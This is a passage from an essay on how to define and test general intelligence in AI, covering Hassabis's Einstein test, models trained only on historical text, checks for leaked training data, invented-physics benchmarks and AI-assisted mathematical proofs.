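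The last point is right, and the Aristotle case supports it. His failure to discover relativity would not lead us to deny that he had general intelligence. But the first two tiers mostly show what models can do after training, and give little evidence of how they would cope with a domain absent from that training.

Several philosophers replied on Daily Nous. Daniel Story noticed that the Comment starts from a definition based on almost all cognitive tasks a human can do, but later calls it anthropocentric to require tasks that involve a body. Chen and colleagues defend the exclusion with the example of Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis did not make him less intelligent. They could also say that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, but then they would have to specify which tasks are. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, likewise objects that Chen and colleagues shift from "general intelligence"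 to "AGI". Kenny Easwaran pointed out that they assume humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody has it. Their conclusion therefore gives LeCun, who holds that view, no reason to change his mind.

Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour alone, because an enormous look-up table could list a good answer to everything one might type without being intelligent. When we infer intelligence from another person's behaviour, we also know that the person has a brain like ours. Maudlin is right that behaviour can't prove intelligence, even in tests of learning, since a large enough table could list the right response to every possible course of lessons. But no such table would fit in the universe, so a real machine that kept mastering new domains would have to be doing something other than looking up responses.

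*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's reply to the Comment, accuses Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI, which emphasised coping with new situations. The reply argues that high scores on well-known tests are poor evidence of this ability, because developers may train models on the tests or on similar material. It also argues that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In one comparison, language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but gave confident verdicts where people hesitated for lack of evidence.

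Quattrociocchi and colleagues' point about new situations is the strongest reply to the Comment. Their appeal to hidden processes fits badly with the original meaning, for which they cite Legg and Hutter, because Legg and Hutter's definition ignores how an agent works inside. They also list weaknesses of early 2026 systems, such as a lack of persistent goals and trouble with long chains of reasoning, that may not apply to later ones.

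Whether AGI has arrived thus depends heavily on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2025 would not qualify even by the standard of a well-educated adult, because that standard requires competence across the whole range of abilities. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consulting firm Forrester, uses a definition under which a system need not be general to count as AGI. It announces the arrival of the first of four stages of AGI, in which a system works within a specific domain under close supervision.

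### What a system can come to master

A newborn Aristotle would fail every test of what he could already do. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about people with little schooling. They call ordinary intelligence tests static because they measure what someone can do at the time. In a dynamic test, the tester sets a series of problems and gives feedback after each attempt, acting as a kind of teacher. Such tests are expensive with people and leave more room for the tester's bias, but with machines a computer can do the teaching.

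The Aristotle case supports defining a system's generality as the extent to which it can master new domains, regardless of how much it knows at the start. Humans are still a useful reference point, for instance in deciding how wide a range of domains to test, but they don't set the upper limit. A machine that could learn everything people can, as well as some domains we can't, would be more general than we are.

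This criterion needs a time limit. Legg and Hutter observe that immediate success at a hard problem reflects experience, while success after a very long time may require only trying every possible answer. Human education suggests that a reasonable limit might be about twenty years, since a child born in 1900 could go from learning the alphabet to understanding relativity in that time. For a faster machine, the limit might be fewer years but the same number of lessons.

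For some purposes, what a system can do now matters more than what it could learn to do. An employer wants to know its present abilities, and so does anyone worried that it might help to make a weapon. Pauli, born in 1900, was able to learn relativity later, but he could not do physics as a newborn.

Comparing human and artificial generality also requires deciding what counts as the learner. Pauli kept the same brain from school to his survey of relativity, whereas a company may train a model, release it in a fixed form, and later train a new version on new material. If engineers have to redesign the system for every new domain, some of the ability to learn belongs to the engineers. Legg and Hutter note that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Aristotle's teachers in 1900 would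 have given him lessons and books, but would not have redesigned his brain when he moved from algebra to physics.

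## What happens when a machine is given a comparable test?

Engineers can train a language model only on text from before a chosen date, then test it on ideas that came later, much as one might test an Aristotle who had grown up without those ideas. The best-known proposal of this kind is to test whether the model can discover the later ideas itself, which is a test most people would fail.

### The Einstein test

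In February 2026 Hassabis told a summit in New Delhi how he would test whether a system was AGI. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes him as proposing "training an AI system with a knowledge cut off at 1911" and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports his view that current systems only solve what already exists and don't produce new scientific hypotheses of this calibre.

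Three months later David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues published a fuller procedure in *Communications of the ACM*.

1. The developers hand over the system's design and training procedure, and a committee of experts picks a past breakthrough.
2. The committee collects what people knew before the breakthrough and removes anything later. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test, but it gets no other outside knowledge.
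3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time had not solved, without pointing towards the answer.
4. Experts act as the system's research assistants. If it asks for the result of an experiment that people could have done at the time, they supply the data.
5. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or goes beyond it.

The old problems are hard to describe without giving away the answer. For special relativity, Benrimoh and colleagues suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody had observed this effect in 1905. Einstein derived it from his theory, so the question would already contain one of his main results. Judges might also accept the equations of Lorentz and Poincaré as formally equivalent to Einstein's theory, even if the system's theory kept a single true time and so missed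 his main conclusion.

Hassabis's 1911 cut-off also makes his test easier than it sounds, because the system could have read Einstein's first paper linking gravity with acceleration and the mathematics he later needed. It would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of spacetime and find the ten field equations, which took Einstein four more years.

Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed this test. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Elon Musk's objection that it defines superintelligence rather than AGI, because Einstein was so exceptional. Musk is right that it is too hard a test of AGI. A machine's failure to discover relativity, like Aristotle's, would give us almost no evidence of what it could learn.

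### Models that have read only old text

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt at Hassabis's test, Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis. Hla trained a model on pre-1900 text, and the model did not produce the theory of relativity.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present talkie, which they believe is the largest model of this kind. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. This text includes writing from the 1920s, when newspapers and popular books often discussed Einstein, so talkie can't be used for the relativity test. Levine and colleagues suggest testing such models on later ideas, like those in Turing's 1936 paper.

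Levine and colleagues have already run an experiment that is closer to the learning version. They showed talkie and smaller models of the same kind a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. A problem counted as solved if at least one of a hundred attempts was right. Every correct solution was a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the model was shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but one changed character is weak evidence when a hundred attempts are allowed. They acknowledge that there is a long way to go, though scores rose slowly and steadily as the models grew.

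Failures by models this small are weak evidence about larger models. Nobody would expect a model as weak as talkie to do original physics, whatever text it was trained on. *Chronologic* (2026) measures how well models represent the past. On its knowledge questions, talkie, which was trained on historical text, scores about 23, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, a modern model, scores about 98.

The old text is also often badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that models learn only 30 per cent as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old books as from human transcriptions, and about 70 per cent as efficiently after some automatic cleaning. Half the words are garbled in their sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, and machine transcription is unlikely to handle tensor equations any better.

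To separate the effect of old text from the effect of size, Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin", a model with the same design, trained on web pages with the same amount of computation. On average talkie does worse than its twin, but leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 removes about half of the gap. The two models perform similarly on basic language understanding and handling numbers.

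However, talkie's training text is scarce only compared with that of other language models. If four tokens make about three words, talkie was trained on nearly 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a child hears by early adolescence and far more than Pauli needed.

### How leaked answers can fake success

A model could also appear to pass because the answer had leaked into its training. When Levine and colleagues asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed his laws. It can also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such facts get into the training data through misdated books, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old ones. Modern transcription software also sometimes invents text that contains modern facts. Levine and colleagues used two of Anthropic's Claude models, which were trained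 on modern text, to rate talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that feedback from a modern model shapes talkie's behaviour.

A leak about Roosevelt is easy to notice. But a single modern preface that described gravity as curved spacetime could give away the most important idea in general relativity, and the model's output might then look like an independent discovery.

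*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for leaks of later text into a model's training data, using questions on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can answer questions about events after its cut-off, its training data includes later text. But a wrong answer doesn't rule out a leak, since a model may fail to answer a question about an event that was in its training data. A modern model also helped to choose the events, so the selection favours events that modern models can answer questions about.

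*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows that disguising the problem for a modern model, though much cheaper, doesn't work for relativity. A model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival theories reinterpreted the accepted picture, in episodes such as Einstein against Lorentz. With the real names, it was right 87 per cent of the time. With every name replaced, its overall score fell to 48 per cent, no better than guessing. But it was still right every time on relativity, because it recognised the formula for γ from its shape.

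### Can a machine choose the axioms?

If a large model trained on clean old text with no leaks still failed, Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, predicts where it would get stuck. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, starts from a diagram Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. In the diagram, experience leads by an intuitive jump to axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory, and logic leads from the axioms to testable conclusions. Zahavy thinks language models are rapidly mastering the logic. Given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, a model could plausibly derive general relativity, and it might even have caught the mistaken assumption about weak gravity that delayed him. But Zahavy argues models can't make the jump to the axioms.

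One reason is that these systems learn by reducing the errors in their predictions, and Newton's theory left hardly any to reduce. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that bodies fall at the same rate whatever their mass. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Training a system only to fit the data would have given it no reason to change its model of space and time.

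Zahavy's other reason is that Einstein found his principle by imagining what a falling man would feel, whereas a language model has only read about falling. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He denies that they can invent a cause that no one has described yet. He proposes giving them simulated worlds where they can act and see what happens.

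Zahavy is probably right that the axioms were the hard part, since Pauli could do so much once he had them. His claim that language models can't find axioms is less well supported. By his own account, Einstein set out to remove a conflict between Newton's action at a distance and the new theories of fields, and Zahavy thinks a model could notice a conflict of that kind. So a model would have something to work on besides errors in its predictions. The evidence that bodily feeling was important comes largely from Einstein's recollections, and nobody has shown that it was the only route to the axioms. Hassabis's test wouldn't settle the question, because a model with a 1911 cut-off could read about the link between acceleration and gravity in Einstein's own papers.

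### Worlds with other laws

Testers can also avoid leaks by inventing the physics. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave three language models ten or twelve everyday observations from an invented world and asked them to work out its rules. The models then had to restate their rules in a usable form, predict new cases and check their work for mistakes. Zhang banned words such as "inertia" and "energy" so that the models couldn't just recite a textbook.

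In his simplest world, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so a block moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops the moment they let go. The next world uses Aristotle's mechanics without being labelled as his. In the third, Decay World, every measurable property of a closed system, such as the swing of a spring or the warmth of a sealed cup, shrinks by 1 per cent a second. Each model made five attempts at each world, and the table shows how many it passed.

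| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total (of 15) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Force produces speed | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the failures came from slipping back into ordinary physics. In Aristotle's world, Claude once predicted that a feather would fall straight down in a chamber without air, when an Aristotelian should have denied that such a chamber could exist. In Decay World, all 60 of the models' numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong amount, most often because the model applied the decay to energy. A spring that swings 10 centimetres should swing 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds, because the swing shrinks by 1 per cent a second. If its energy shrank at that rate, it would swing about 6 centimetres, because the energy depends on the square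 of the swing. The models were also poor at checking their own work. In each world, they reported no error in at least two-thirds of their reviews of faulty work.

Zhang's standard is strict. GPT-5.5 got all the rules and predictions right in the first world, but failed three times because its lists of rules were badly organised. Zhang didn't test people, who might also slip back into old assumptions, as McCloskey's students did with curved tubes. Like the adult Aristotle, the models already had a complete physics of their own, so their failures are weak evidence about what they could have learned without it.

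Newer systems may do better. In *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), the British research agency ARIA describes a similar test, in which AI systems ran experiments in five virtual worlds with unfamiliar laws. The agency found a sharp rise in ability over the preceding six months, but it varied a good deal between worlds and between models.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, does have a human baseline. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best AI scored about 0.5 per cent at release, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July.

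In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9 per cent the same day with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models from different companies. The higher score suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was in keeping track of what had already happened, which a human player can do with a notebook.

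In Zhang's worlds and in these games, nobody teaches the rules, so the learner has to make a small discovery. The games are a fairer comparison than the Einstein test because ordinary people can solve them. Solving them is still far from discovering relativity, since somebody designed them to be learned quickly.

### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem has no published answer that a system could have seen in training. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that systems at Google DeepMind solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years. The systems wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

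On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the result the next day. The formal proof is about 17 million lines long. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that Lean checks whether each step follows, but experts still have to check that the theorem in the file is the one they care about. The certification included this check for the classical hypothesis, but it did not extend to the generalised version that Alpöge also claims. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award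 its million-dollar prize. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

Alpöge set the direction, but Claude did much more than check his work. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes his admission that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he has only a limited command of some of the mathematics involved. This makes it hard to maintain that language models only repeat what they have read. It counts less clearly against Zahavy, because the question was 167 years old and the axioms of mathematics were fixed. NewsNowGR quotes Giorgos Evangelopoulos as saying that such systems are impressive at finding the needle once somebody else has built the haystack.

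Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that physics requires observation as well as valid proof, because a consistent theory may describe a universe other than ours. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran released 83 pages on an approach to quantum gravity that he had developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. Its claims remain unverified, and according to IO+, one physicist found problems that the AI had introduced and another called the work a publicity stunt.

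### Teaching relativity to a machine from 1899

Current models could very probably pass a university examination in relativity. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and that some of its disagreements with the experts exposed mistakes in the experts' solutions. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a Yale-led study of 250 answers marked wrong on physics tests, of which only 12 contained a real physics error by the model. But these models were trained on an enormous amount of physics, so their marks don't show how well they would learn a theory that was new to them.

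A direct test of that could go as follows.

1. Engineers train one model on text from before 1900 and a twin of the same size on modern text. If the twin can't solve relativity problems either, the models are too weak for the test to mean much.
2. The older model sits an examination before any lessons. A good mark would point to a leak.
3. It then studies relativity from textbooks and exercises, with a teacher who answers its questions. A limit of four million words would roughly match what Pauli had to read for his survey. The engineers may not redesign the model for the subject.
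4. Physicists examine it on problems they have just written, such as new versions of the volcano question.
5. A second copy of the older model studies an invented theory of similar difficulty, for which no textbook existed before the test.

The invented theory is a check for leaked knowledge of relativity that appears only after a lesson prompts it. If the copy taught the invented theory learned much less than the copy taught relativity, a leak would be one likely explanation, though relativity might also fit better with the physics in both copies' training data.

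Hake's normalised gain would allow a comparison between a model and people. Honours students who took Scherr's tutorials got about 50 per cent on the volcano question, while a class that had not yet studied relativity got 5 per cent. This is a gain of (50 − 5)/(100 − 5), or 0.47. A model that rose from 10 to 55 per cent would have a gain of 0.5. If it had been given the same lessons and questions, it would have learned about as much from the lessons as the students did.

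talkie is probably too weak for such a course. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A cut-off of 1900 would leave them with less. The original ChatGPT had read plenty about relativity and still made elementary mistakes in physics, so the first model to take the course might fail for the same reasons as its modern twin.
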